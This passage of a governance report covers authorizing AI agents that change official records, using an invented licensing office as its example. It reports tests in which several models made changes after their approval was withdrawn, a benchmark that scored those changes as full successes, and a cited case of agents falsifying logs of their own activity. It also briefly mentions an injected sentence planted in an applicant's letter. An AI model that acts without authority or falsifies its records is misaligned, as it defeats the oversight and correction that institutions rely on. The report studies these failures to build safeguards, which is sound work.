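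The products organisations can already buy offer coarser control than any of these designs. Surapani and colleagues find that the access systems of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms can identify an agent and restrict the categories of tool or service it uses. But the system receiving the agent's request gets the agent's identity without the limits its human sponsor set, and the credential doesn't show which task justifies the request.

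| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth access tokens | Published standard, widely deployed |
| Token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests | Published standards, but each system has to support them |
| Macaroons | Usable format, not yet well integrated with web standards |
| Agent permissions on cloud platforms | Deployed, mostly for broad categories of access |
| Authenticated delegation | Research proposal |
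| OpenID Foundation paper | Guidance and a list of open problems |
| Compositional authorization | Research framework with public code |
| Authority Protocol | One company's architecture for payments |

### Where NIST and the IETF have got to

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has no finished standard for AI agents. Kasselman and colleagues' document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The third revision dates from July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. Employees of companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta wrote the draft, which mostly combines existing standards. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), a draft from Alibaba also published in July, combines several OAuth extensions to cover users' consent and delegation through several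 agents.

Kasselman and colleagues leave two steps out of scope: translating an agent's task, which usually arrives in ordinary language, into the specific permissions it needs, and deciding what an organisation's authorization policy should look like. A technical draft can reasonably omit these steps because they depend heavily on local circumstances. But the licensing office would have to work through both to connect the registrar's signed document to the tokens its server issues.

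NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October, it published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which lists ten principles.

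Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and eventually a practical guide with example systems.

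The project was still at an early stage in November, when its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invited comments but did not yet have a draft project description. NCCoE is the NIST centre that runs the project. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term American federal agencies must now use for AI.

Tracing an agent to whoever launched it would improve on the log in the original licensing office, but it would establish only that the administrator connected the agent. An investigator would still have to find out whether the administrator was entitled to do so.

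### A valid token from the wrong issuer

A valid signature proves who issued a grant and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the issuer had the authority to make it.

Suppose the same IT administrator also runs the board's authorization server. Without asking anyone, the administrator adds a rule that lets the agent refuse licences, and enters "registrar" as the person it acts for. The server signs the resulting tokens with the board's key. The register checks the signature, the expiry time, the action and the application number. Every check passes, so the builder receives a refusal that the registrar never authorized. The "basis" field doesn't prevent this, because the administrator can enter the number of a document that doesn't exist or that covers only renewals.

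The office can make this harder by having the registrar sign each type of grant with a private key that the administrator doesn't control. The register would then reject any token that lacked a matching grant from the registrar. This approach borrows from South and colleagues' delegation token, which the user signs. The approach works only if the administrator can't register a new key in the registrar's name, so someone outside the IT department should have to approve any key change.

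If the statute requires the registrar to decide personally, the register can verify every part of the grant, including the registrar's genuine signature, and still let the agent make decisions that the registrar had no right to delegate. Someone has to check whether the statute allows delegation before the office writes the rule, and record the answer where the people who maintain the authorization server can find it.

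## What happens if authority is withdrawn before the agent changes the record?

Suppose the registrar approves the renewal of builder's licence 4417 at 10:00. The agent reads the approval, collects a token that lasts until 15:00 and starts preparing the entry. At 10:02, a homeowner complains that the builder abandoned a half-finished roof, and the registrar withdraws the approval. At 10:03, the agent sends its command. The register checks the token, which has a genuine signature, has not expired and names the right application. It also checks whether anyone has edited the application since the agent read it. It finds no edits, because the registrar's approvals are in a different system, so it renews the licence.

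Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft from a group that works on identity standards, treats it as a central weakness of delegation to AI agents. An agent may carry on after losing authority halfway through a job, when a person would stop. The draft also describes "ghost execution", in which an agent's credentials keep working after the purpose behind them has ended. An agent that the office connected to clear one backlog might still be renewing licences a year later. The draft recommends that systems refuse an action by default when they cannot confirm current authority, with deliberately designed exceptions such as emergency access.

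### Five conditions at the moment of commit

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. A system should make a change only if, at the moment of commit, at least one justification meets all of the following conditions.

| Condition | What the system checks | For licence 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval for this change exists and nobody has withdrawn it | The registrar's approval still stands |
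| Current facts | The facts behind the approval still hold | The insurance certificate and complaints file are the versions the registrar saw |
| Completed prerequisites | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The fee has cleared |
| Exact match | The requested change is the approved one | The command renews 4417, not 4471 |
| Permitted route | The agent may still make the change in this way | The office has not cancelled the task or given it to someone else |

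An institution can drop the conditions on facts, prerequisites and route where they don't matter. But every change must exactly match what was authorized, and the authority must still be in force when the agent makes the change.

The system has to check the approval and write the change in one indivisible step, for example by locking the approval and the application until it finishes. Otherwise, the registrar could withdraw the approval between the check and the write. Santos-Grueiro compared these approaches on three small services, using 12 changes that should go through and 12 that should not. Services that rechecked only the record before writing made nine of the 12 forbidden changes, including every one in which authority disappeared after the check. Services that tested all the conditions while holding the lock made none of the forbidden changes and all 12 permitted ones.

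Similar faults have occurred in agent products. Santos-Grueiro counted 17 published security advisories in which an approval failed to cover what the software then did. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action. In the other five, the software still relied on the approval after the facts or rules it depended on had changed.

### Two approvals that don't add up to one

All the conditions must hold for the same justification. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent trying to update a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it.

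| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force | Yes | No |
| Given for the current version of the ticket | No | Yes |

A program might ask whether any approval is in force, and find approval 3. It might then ask whether any approval refers to the current version, and find approval 4. Both answers are correct and nobody has forged anything, but no approval now in force covers the ticket as it stands. The program has tested the wrong statement:

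Wrong: for every condition, some approval meets it (∀ condition ∃ approval)

Right: some approval meets every condition (∃ approval ∀ condition)

The remedy is to include in each piece of evidence the identifier of its approval, so that a program cannot combine evidence from two approvals. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that every change accepted under this rule has an approval that is still in force and was given for the current version, provided that the systems issuing the evidence are honest and never reuse an approval's identifier. Such mixing appeared only in cases constructed for the tests, so it may be rare in practice.

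The rule also means that one valid approval is enough. If the registrar and a deputy both approve the current version of an application and the registrar then withdraws, the deputy's approval still supports the renewal. That suits an office where either of them may decide. But the result would be wrong if the registrar withdrew because of the abandoned roof and meant to stop the renewal. To prevent this, the office would have to make every approval also depend on the registrar not having objected.

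### Do agents notice that authority has gone?

An agent could avoid acting on withdrawn authority by checking again before it changes the record, or by responding to a warning. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 invented tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a local service. The agent's instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through most runs, the approval or one of those conditions changed.

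Each task had 16 conditions, eight on an unprotected service that simply carried out the agent's command and eight on a service that applied commit-time authorization. On each service, the task ran twice with no change and once for each combination of two changes and three arrangements. In the three arrangements, the agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. Each model had 36 runs with a change under each arrangement. The table shows how many runs on the unprotected service ended with the agent completing the task through an unauthorized change.

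| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

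The "no signal" column makes the agents look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent could not have discovered the change with its tools, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. Withdrawn approvals were among these undetectable changes. The 22 runs account for 17 of GPT's 25 unauthorized completions and 21 of Sonnet's 30. But in the other 14 runs, the agent could have discovered the change by reading the record again. GPT still made an unauthorized change in eight of those 14, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in six of the 11 that its provider answered.

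Notices worked well for the three stronger models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 remaining failures occurred because it sent the final command together with the preparatory one, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped GPT most. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs and had 23 fewer unauthorized completions than with no signal. Sonnet looked it up in 12 runs and had eight fewer. Qwen never looked it up, and its total stayed the same.

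An office should therefore send notices, but it can't rely on them, because the registrar may withdraw an approval after the agent's last check. Sometimes the agent has no chance to check again. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its proposed change. When approval arrives, the toolkit makes the change without rereading the record or consulting the model again. In 23 test runs in which the record or the approval changed during the pause, the toolkit made 28 unauthorized changes that no model could have prevented.

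### What the protected service adds

The service that applied commit-time authorization made no unauthorized changes, but this was guaranteed because the experiment's scoring used the same rule as the service. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. For each model, 42 runs on this service left a legitimate way to proceed, such as renewing an outdated fact or finishing a missing step. GPT found it in 30 of them, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. In another 66 runs, the right response was to stop.

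Refusals can also be unnecessary. In one test, all five models sent two changes together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first change created version 8, so the service refused the second because its approval was tied to the whole record. Most clerks would find that refusal pointless if the first change had corrected a builder's telephone number and the second had renewed the licence. In a separate test, services that tied each approval only to the facts relevant to that change accepted all nine harmless cases, while services that counted every change anywhere in the system refused all nine. The licensing office would do better to tie approval of a renewal to the insurance certificate and the complaints file than to every field in the application.

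All these tasks were synthetic, and each ran once per condition, so the percentages are not estimates of how often deployed agents act without authority.

### Full marks for unauthorized changes

An institution that measures only whether its agent reaches the right result may never discover that the agent acted after permission was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) from τ-bench, a standard test of agents that use tools. The experiment added a rule that the account holder could withdraw permission, then withdrew that permission immediately before the agent's first change. Across the five models, the agents completed 13 tasks without permission, and the benchmark's official scorer gave all 13 full credit.

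The scorer compared the final database with the expected one, as its designers intended. The licensing office would get the same false reassurance if it tested its agent only by checking whether each renewed builder met the requirements. That test would miss any renewal the agent made for a qualified builder after the registrar had withdrawn the agent's authority.

### Reservations can outlive a withdrawal

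The indivisible check is straightforward when one system holds both the approval and the record. In the licensing office, however, the register can lock its own entries but not the registrar's approvals, which are in another system. Santos-Grueiro connects the two with a reservation, which is a temporary grant that the register can use once:

1. The approval system checks the justification and issues a reservation for one exact change to one version of the record, with an expiry time and a number that nobody can use twice.
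2. The register checks the reservation, makes the change and marks the number as used, all in one step.

The register does not contact the approval system again in the second step, so it will not detect a withdrawal made between the two steps. In one test, the approval system issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The owner withdrew the approval at tick 11. The service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 but refused it at tick 13.

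If a reservation lasts for a time τ and each system's clock is wrong by at most ε, the register can use the reservation no later than

τ + 2ε

after its issue. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, a withdrawn approval could still take effect for up to 1.01 seconds after the reservation's issue. That seems acceptable for a licence renewal, whereas a ten-minute reservation would defeat much of the purpose.

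Very short reservations can expire before workers use them. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none of their 100-millisecond reservations lasted long enough, but over 95% did once each worker had its own process and a different record to change. An institution that needs withdrawals to take effect instantly has to let the approval system cancel reservations or make both systems agree on each commit.

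CommitGate, the program that selects a complete justification, typically added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check. It added less than a millisecond on average to the whole process, which took roughly 50 milliseconds. These delays are relative to a simpler program that enforced the same policy and also used reservations, so they don't measure how much delay such checks would add to a system that had none.

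### What the method takes for granted

The guarantees depend on honest issuers, complete policies, and every change going through the check. If the IT administrator controls the approval system and issues approvals in the registrar's name, an unauthorized renewal will meet all five conditions. If the policy omits new complaints from the relevant facts, the register will renew the licence of a builder who received a complaint a minute ago. An administrator who edits the table by hand bypasses the check entirely. Santos-Grueiro states these assumptions and gives formal counterexamples showing what goes wrong without some of them.

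Another set of tests supports the narrower point that systems should recheck authority at the time of action. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested 112 scripted operations based on outdated authority, for instance because the approval had been revoked or had expired, or because the authorization service was unavailable. A system that relied on the original approval stopped none of them, while one that rechecked before each sensitive operation stopped all 112. The rechecking system also let agents recover from problems in all 16 cases where they still had authority, and in another 16 after they refreshed outdated information. The tests were local and did not cover withdrawal across many separate systems.

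### Withdrawing authority from work in progress

Suppose the registrar ends the whole renewals project at noon. The administrator cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and confirms that its program has stopped. At 12:10, another renewal appears in the register because the agent had put it in a second program's queue at 11:55, and that program has its own login.

Zhu and Wang (2026) analyse a case of this kind in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Cancelling a task, ending a program and revoking a token each close one path to the record but may leave others open. Shutting down the second program would close this path, but that program might also be correcting addresses for another department, under authority that the registrar's decision doesn't affect.

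The proposed solution starts with a recorded cut-off, after which nobody can issue new permissions under the old authority. Each system that could still make a change then blocks requests that rely on that authority. The institution has to account for every message in transit and every change that a system accepted before it began blocking them. A shared program may continue only with work that has separate and sufficient authority.

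The procedure classifies the old authority as finished, still active, or unknown. Zhu and Wang never treat a system's silence as proof that work has stopped. In their tests, cancelling the task did not prevent a late change in either of two runs, and a cut-off without barriers did not prevent one in another run. The cut-off and barriers together prevented it in both runs that combined them. Zhu and Wang did not test the procedure on commercial services. If a service offered neither barriers nor reliable status information, the institution would be unable to tell whether the old authority was still active.

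The effect of a withdrawal also depends on how far each request has progressed. Zhou and Zhang point out that once an agent has submitted a request, revoking its credential doesn't cancel that request. If the connection fails before the agent receives a reply, revocation stops it from trying again, but the office has to check the register to find out whether the first attempt succeeded. If the renewal went through before noon, ending the project does not reverse it, and somebody with authority has to make a new decision about the licence.

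### If nobody is able to withdraw the grant

All of this assumes that the person who gave the authority can take it back. The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues that current standards make the same unstated assumption. Its draft proposes that systems consider the "subject agency state", meaning how far the person who gave the authority can still direct, confirm or revoke an agent's actions. It lists five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. If the person became unresponsive, for example, control would pass to someone they had designated earlier.

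This matters less for a registrar, whose deputy or successor can usually act for the office, than for an elderly man whose agent renews his insurance and pays his carers. Under the proposal, a system would infer someone's condition partly from how they normally respond, and would stop treating their new instructions as authoritative if it judged them impaired. But a mistaken judgement could prevent a competent person from withdrawing the agent's authority. According to the draft, nobody has settled who should make that judgement.

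### Does authority lapse when the agent changes?

The draft deliberately leaves out changes in the agent itself. Suppose the licensing office tests its agent on 500 old applications before the registrar signs the delegation, and a few months later the vendor replaces the underlying model. The agent keeps its name, login and valid token, but the office has never tested the model that now decides applications.

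*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a paper from November 2026, would make the agent's authority depend on evidence that still applies to it. The 500 test results are still accurate for the old model but are little evidence of how the new one performs, so they no longer support the claim that the agent can judge insurance certificates. The office's policy then determines what the agent may do. It might let the agent draft renewals for a person to enter until someone repeats the test. Good results could restore the agent's authority, up to the ceiling the registrar set.

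The system numbers each successive state of the agent's authority. In the paper's example, a trading agent receives permission for an order under number 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the number rises to 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it because it carries the old number, even though nobody has edited a policy or revoked a token.

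An agent can also lose authority when it has not changed. A trading agent tested in calm markets may lose authority when prices become volatile. The licensing office's agent might lose authority if insurers introduced a new form of certificate that was not among the 500 test cases. But many updates to an agent would not affect its authority, because none of the evidence for that authority depended on the part that changed. The paper tested these ideas only with a prototype for trading and a simulated broker.

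Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, take a related approach. Each grant lists the kinds of change that leave it in force, and any other change suspends it, even for actions the agent was already allowed to take. They also apply the overlap rule to a fixed ceiling, so the agent receives only the proposed powers that the ceiling also contains. If the registrar's ceiling leaves out refusals, an updated agent that asks for the power to refuse still doesn't get it. A good record may justify giving the agent more of the powers below the ceiling, but it cannot raise the ceiling, partly because the agent may have produced that record itself.

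Their list of relevant changes goes well beyond new models:

- the model, instructions or stored memory;
- tools and credentials;
- other agents that it passes work to;
- the stage of the task, as when it moves from drafting a letter to sending it;
- outside material that becomes a lasting influence on its behaviour;
- the safeguards around it, such as approval rules and logs.

It is hard to decide how sensitive the rule should be. A grant tied to the agent's exact state would lapse whenever someone corrected a spelling mistake in its instructions or the agent added a new case to its memory, while one tied only to its list of tools would remain valid even if the model were replaced. Zhang and Zhang prefer a list suited to each task, but they have not measured how often such a list would suspend an agent unnecessarily.

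Nobody reappoints a human clerk each time the clerk forgets something, picks up a bad habit or comes back from a training course with new ideas. Small updates to a model seem comparable. Replacing the model is more like replacing the clerk, and a new clerk doesn't acquire the old one's authority by sitting at the same desk. The office can also easily miss a change of model if the vendor does not announce it, and none of these systems can respond to a change that nobody reports to them.

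Suspending the agent's access removes its permission, but not necessarily its authority. If the registrar's document gives power to "the renewals agent" and does not mention model updates, the vendor could argue that the agent still holds that power after its model is replaced. The registrar can avoid this argument by stating in the document which changes end the delegation.

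## What should an explicit authorization for a record-changing agent specify?

Governments already sign documents that let software make decisions. The Australian Government's *Biosecurity (Electronic Decisions) Determination 2023* is three pages long. Adam Fennessy signed it as Director of Biosecurity on 13 December 2023. It identifies the section of the Act that allows it and lists, by number, the provisions under which a computer program may make decisions. It also lists who may use the program, including biosecurity officers, airlines and ships' masters. These users must enter information accurately and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

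The determination does not identify a version of the program, cap the number of decisions or explain how to challenge a decision. These gaps matter more for an AI agent, which chooses its own steps, than for a program with one fixed function. An authorization for an agent should cover fourteen items, each guarding against a particular failure.

### Where the authority comes from

The authorization should begin by naming the legal or organisational source of the authority it grants, such as a section of a statute, a board resolution or a line in a company's approval policy. Without a source, nobody can tell whether the person who signed had the power to delegate. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning the use of agents, separates three conditions for deployment: evidence that the system works, permission under law, contract and the organisation's policy, and an accountable decision to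 accept the remaining risk. Meeting one condition does not establish the others. An agent that handled 99% of past applications correctly still needs permission to renew a licence. If a statute clearly grants that permission, the institution still needs evidence that the agent can do the work, such as reading an insurance certificate.

The document should also identify who grants the authority and what entitles them to grant it. This guards against a grant from someone like the IT administrator, who can configure the agent but has no authority to decide what it may change. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that a record can show who signed without explaining why they found the decision justified. The registrar should therefore cite the legal advice and test results behind the signature, so that a successor can judge whether that evidence is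 still valid.

The authorization should also name the person responsible for the agent's daily operation. This person may not be the one who signed it, but they need the power to stop the agent. If the document doesn't name them, the registrar and IT can blame each other for a wrong renewal. It should give both a name and a post, because a name becomes outdated when the person changes jobs, and a post can stay vacant for months without anyone noticing.

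### What the agent may change

The authorization should identify the agent, its account and the version the office tested. Otherwise, an untested replacement can inherit the old agent's authority along with its login.

The authorization should then state the exact change of status, from one value to another, and its legal effect. For example, "change 'pending' to 'renewed', which extends the licence by one year" excludes refusals, which an instruction to "process applications" could cover. The authorization must also define the records it covers. If electricians' licences are in the same table as builders' licences but also require a safety certificate, an agent applying the builders' rule would renew electricians who don't have one.

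The authorization should next specify the required evidence, including which facts must hold, where they come from and who checks them. This guards against renewals based on a forged certificate or on the agent's own assurance. It should also cover what happens when a check gives no answer. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes two such failures on a company's AI platform, neither involving an attacker. In one, a gateway failed to tie a user's session to one workspace and silently continued with wider access. In the other, the platform reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace although the restriction had not taken effect. The engineers fixed both faults by making the request fail in such cases. Similarly, if the licensing office's complaints file is unavailable, the agent must not assume that there are no complaints.

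Limits on amount should apply to totals as well as to single actions. An insurer's agent with a limit of $10,000 per payment could otherwise pay $18,000 on one claim in two parts. A limit on volume gives people time to notice a mistake before the agent repeats it thousands of times. Suppose 1% of the agent's renewals are wrong and an officer checks a random 50 each day. The probability that a day's sample includes at least one wrong renewal is

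1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

Over five days, with 250 checks, it rises to about 92%. By then, an agent making 2,000 renewals a day will have made about 100 wrong ones, compared with about 25 for an agent limited to 500 a day.

### What the agent must leave to people

The authorization should list the questions that bear on a renewal but that the agent has no right to answer, such as whether a builder is a fit and proper person. Otherwise, an agent told only to renew "qualified" builders may reasonably conclude that it has to judge their character. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on agent security, argues that accountable people should settle in advance which decisions nobody may delegate, and that an agent's authority should narrow as the evidence gets weaker.

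The authorization should state who receives cases outside the agent's authority, with which papers and by what date. A referral that nobody acts on can have the same effect as a refusal. For example, if a builder's licence expires while the application waits, the builder has to stop work even though nobody decided against them.

The authorization should also state which parts of its work the agent may delegate to other programs, so that a program asked only to read certificates doesn't gain the power to renew them.

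### Stopping the agent and correcting its entries

An authorization needs a start date, an end date and a named person who can withdraw it earlier. The end date applies even if everyone has forgotten the agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations discovered unapproved agents, but only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. They call the survey rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned it.

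Each log entry should cite the authorization and the evidence behind it, so that an investigator can trace a renewal to a decision. The agent must not write this log itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention an incident at OpenAI in which agents under evaluation falsified records of their own activity.

Finally, the document should explain how to correct an entry and how to appeal. Otherwise, a clerk may quietly overwrite "renewed" with "pending", and a builder with a complaint may be sent to the IT help desk. Correction should also cover other cases that the same error may have affected. If one insurer's system wrongly confirmed a lapsed policy, the office needs to find every other renewal that relied on that insurer during the same period.

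### A complete authorization for the licensing office

In this version of the example, the legislature has added section 14A to the invented Contractors Licensing Act. The section lets the registrar arrange for a computer program to renew licences, and provides that each renewal "is taken to be" the registrar's decision.

> **Registrar of Contractors: Delegation No. 12**
>
> 1. Source: Section 14A of the Contractors Licensing Act.
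> 2. Granted by: Helen Marsh, Registrar of Contractors. The board's lawyer confirmed on 20 November 2026 that section 14A covers this delegation (advice 31).
> 3. Agent: Renewals Agent, account "renewals-agent", release 3.2, as tested on 500 past applications (report 8). Any change to its model, decision instructions or tools suspends this delegation until the registrar confirms it in writing.
> 4. Permitted change: From "pending" to "renewed", which extends a licence by one year. The agent may make no other change.
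> 5. Records: Renewal applications for general builders' licences that reach the office before the licence expires.
> 6. Evidence: The register must itself confirm that the fee has cleared, the insurer reports cover for the coming year, the complaints file shows nothing open, and court records show no conviction since the last renewal. If a check fails or gives no answer, the application stays "pending".
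> 7. Limits: One renewal per licence per year and 2,000 renewals per day. The agent may not waive or reduce a fee.
> 8. Reserved for people: Refusals, suspensions, licence conditions, and any judgement about a builder's fitness, a complaint's merit or a conviction's relevance.
> 9. Referrals: The agent sends every other application to the duty licensing officer with all its documents and the reason. An officer decides within ten working days. Under section 14(5), the existing licence continues until then.
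> 10. Further delegation: Another program may read documents for the agent. The agent may not pass on the power to renew.
> 11. Duration: 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027. The registrar or deputy may withdraw this delegation at any time, including for applications already in a queue. It pauses while nobody holds or acts in the office of registrar. It ends 30 days after Helen Marsh leaves unless a new or acting registrar confirms it. The register checks all of this at the moment of each renewal.
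> 12. Reasons and logs: The register records the agent, its release, this delegation, the evidence and the time. The agent cannot edit that log. The builder receives a notice that software renewed the licence.
> 13. Correction and appeal: Anyone may report a wrong renewal to the duty officer, who replies within five working days. Only the registrar or deputy may cancel a renewal, after hearing the builder, and must do so in a new entry. The builder may appeal to the Licensing Tribunal.
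> 14. Accountable person: Daniel Reed, deputy registrar. He can stop the agent, and he makes sure that an officer checks 50 random renewals each day.
>
> Signed: Helen Marsh, 27 November 2026

### A routine renewal

A builder whose licence expires on 31 December applies to renew it on 9 December. The agent reads the insurer and policy number from a slightly crooked scan of the insurance certificate. The register uses that number to check with the insurer that the cover is valid, then checks the fee, the complaints file and the court records. All four conditions hold, so the agent requests the renewal. The register confirms that the delegation is in force and that the agent is still on release 3.2 and below its daily limit. It then makes the change and sends the builder a notice.

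An investigator in the original licensing office would have found only the administrator's user name, but here they can trace the log entry to Delegation No. 12, and from there to Helen Marsh and section 14A. A forged certificate would also fail, because the agent only finds the policy number and the insurer confirms the cover. The agent is still useful because certificates come in many layouts and builders often forget to attach a page.

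### An applicant with a disputed conviction

Another builder's court-records check shows a fraud conviction from March. The builder has attached a letter explaining that the conviction belongs to somebody else with the same name.

Under the registrar's earlier rule, which required only valid insurance and no open complaints, the agent would have renewed this licence, because a conviction is not a complaint. Whoever wrote that rule probably didn't think of convictions. Clause 6 of Delegation No. 12 covers this case, and clause 8 bars the agent from deciding whether the letter is convincing, even if it would have judged the letter correctly. Clause 8 also protects the office against a letter containing a planted sentence such as "the court has corrected this record".

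The duty officer receives the court record and the letter as well as the agent's summary. If the dates of birth differ, the officer can renew the licence within minutes. If the conviction is genuine, somebody has to consider whether it makes the builder unfit, which is the kind of judgement the legislature gave to the registrar. The builder can keep working in the meantime, which is fair if the record is wrong but exposes customers to some risk if it is right.

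The test also reveals that a builder with a common name could face the same delay every year, which the document doesn't address. The office could let an officer record that a particular conviction belongs to someone else, and have the register take that into account next time.

### A renewal after the registrar has left office

Helen Marsh leaves on 30 June 2027, and Daniel Reed becomes acting registrar on 5 July. He does not get round to confirming the delegation. Three routine applications arrive during the summer.

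| Date | Who is registrar | Result under clause 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Nobody | The application stays "pending" |
| 12 July | Reed, acting | The agent renews the licence |
| 2 August | Reed, acting | The application stays "pending" because the delegation ended on 30 July |

Renewals pause in early July because under section 14A each renewal is the registrar's decision, and on 2 July there is no registrar. The 30 days give a successor time to read the document without stopping every renewal on the first morning. Renewals from before 30 June remain valid because Marsh's authority was in force when the agent made them.

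The law may set a different rule. Some statutes keep a delegation in force when a new person takes office, and others may end it immediately. The registrar can set a shorter period in the document than the law allows, but not a longer one.

The register also has to show that Marsh has left. If her departure appears only in the personnel system, the agent will keep renewing licences in August and every entry will look valid. Somebody outside the IT department, such as the board's secretary, should therefore be responsible for updating the register and cancelling her signing key on her last day.

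### Five existing proposals

In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky divides government AI into three levels, with stricter controls at each. Advisory systems only propose, bounded agents take reversible actions in restricted settings, and consequential agents can take actions such as altering important records or making decisions with legal effects. A licensing agent would belong at the third level. Tsipursky would also require an "authority statement" for every agent, covering its credentials, network reach, right to run code, access to data, ability to communicate externally, and the actions it can take without approval. This is mostly a list of permissions. The agent in the original licensing office could have had an accurate statement that listed its power to change every application, even if no one had the right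 to give it that power.

Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, comes closest to the first items on the list, though it is still an early draft with a placeholder for an abstract. They hold that automated systems do not generate authority and can only exercise what they receive from a principal, who holds the right or has received it from someone else through a role, contract or statute. They want logs to record the basis for each action as well as the action, and systems to refuse whenever they cannot confirm authority.

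The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, checking running agents against a register of approved ones, and writing explicit "do-not-do" rules. It is joint guidance with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Agents should not change their own permissions, and any authority they delegate should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when human approval is necessary.

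The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out letting an agent refuse a licence. It is less clear whether it rules out Delegation No. 12, because every change the delegation permits favours the applicant, but a wrong renewal can still harm a homeowner.

Tallam sets out seven requirements for systems in which several agents work together, including limited delegation, a fresh check whenever an agent retrieves data, a complete record of each workflow, and a way to trace everything that followed from an unauthorized step. Tallam also wants limits on combining data, since an agent may combine two files it can lawfully read separately and reveal something its user has no right to know. This problem might arise in a benefits decision but rarely does in a licence renewal.

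Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the shortest form, a register with four entries for each agent: a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions the purpose needs, and an expiry date. They model it on a power of attorney, which hands over control only in writing, to a named person, within limits, and in a form its maker can revoke.

The table compares these proposals with the fourteen items. "Partly" means that a proposal covers an item in general terms or covers only some of it.

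| Item | Authority statement and ladder | Identity foundation report | Cyber agencies' guidance | Propagation requirements | Agent register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grantor and their right to grant | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Agent and version | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Exact change of status | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
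| Records covered | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Evidence for each decision | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Amount and volume | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Judgements reserved for people | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Cases sent to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Further delegation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start, end and revocation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
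| Reasons and logs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Correction and appeal | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Accountable person | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

All five limit what an agent may do, keep some record of its actions and provide a way to end its access. None requires the document to state the change in somebody's legal position, as clause 4 does, and none gives the builder a way to appeal. In the row on appeals, "Partly" mainly means that an organisation can trace or reverse an agent's actions.

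These omissions are understandable because the cyber agencies and Tallam are mainly concerned with protecting organisations from their own agents, and an organisation can restore a deleted file without holding a hearing. The Australian biosecurity determination has nearly the opposite strengths. It states exactly the source of the power and the decisions covered but leaves out the version and the volume. A licensing office would therefore benefit from reading the determination alongside the security guidance.

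### Nobody can list every step in advance

An agent may read files in an unexpected order, write to an insurer or ask another program for help. Bucci and Lu accept that nobody can always foresee the full sequence of actions. Ibrahim and Li consider it impractical to govern agents through a predefined set of states, and would rather limit the resources agents can reach under an organisation's existing rules.

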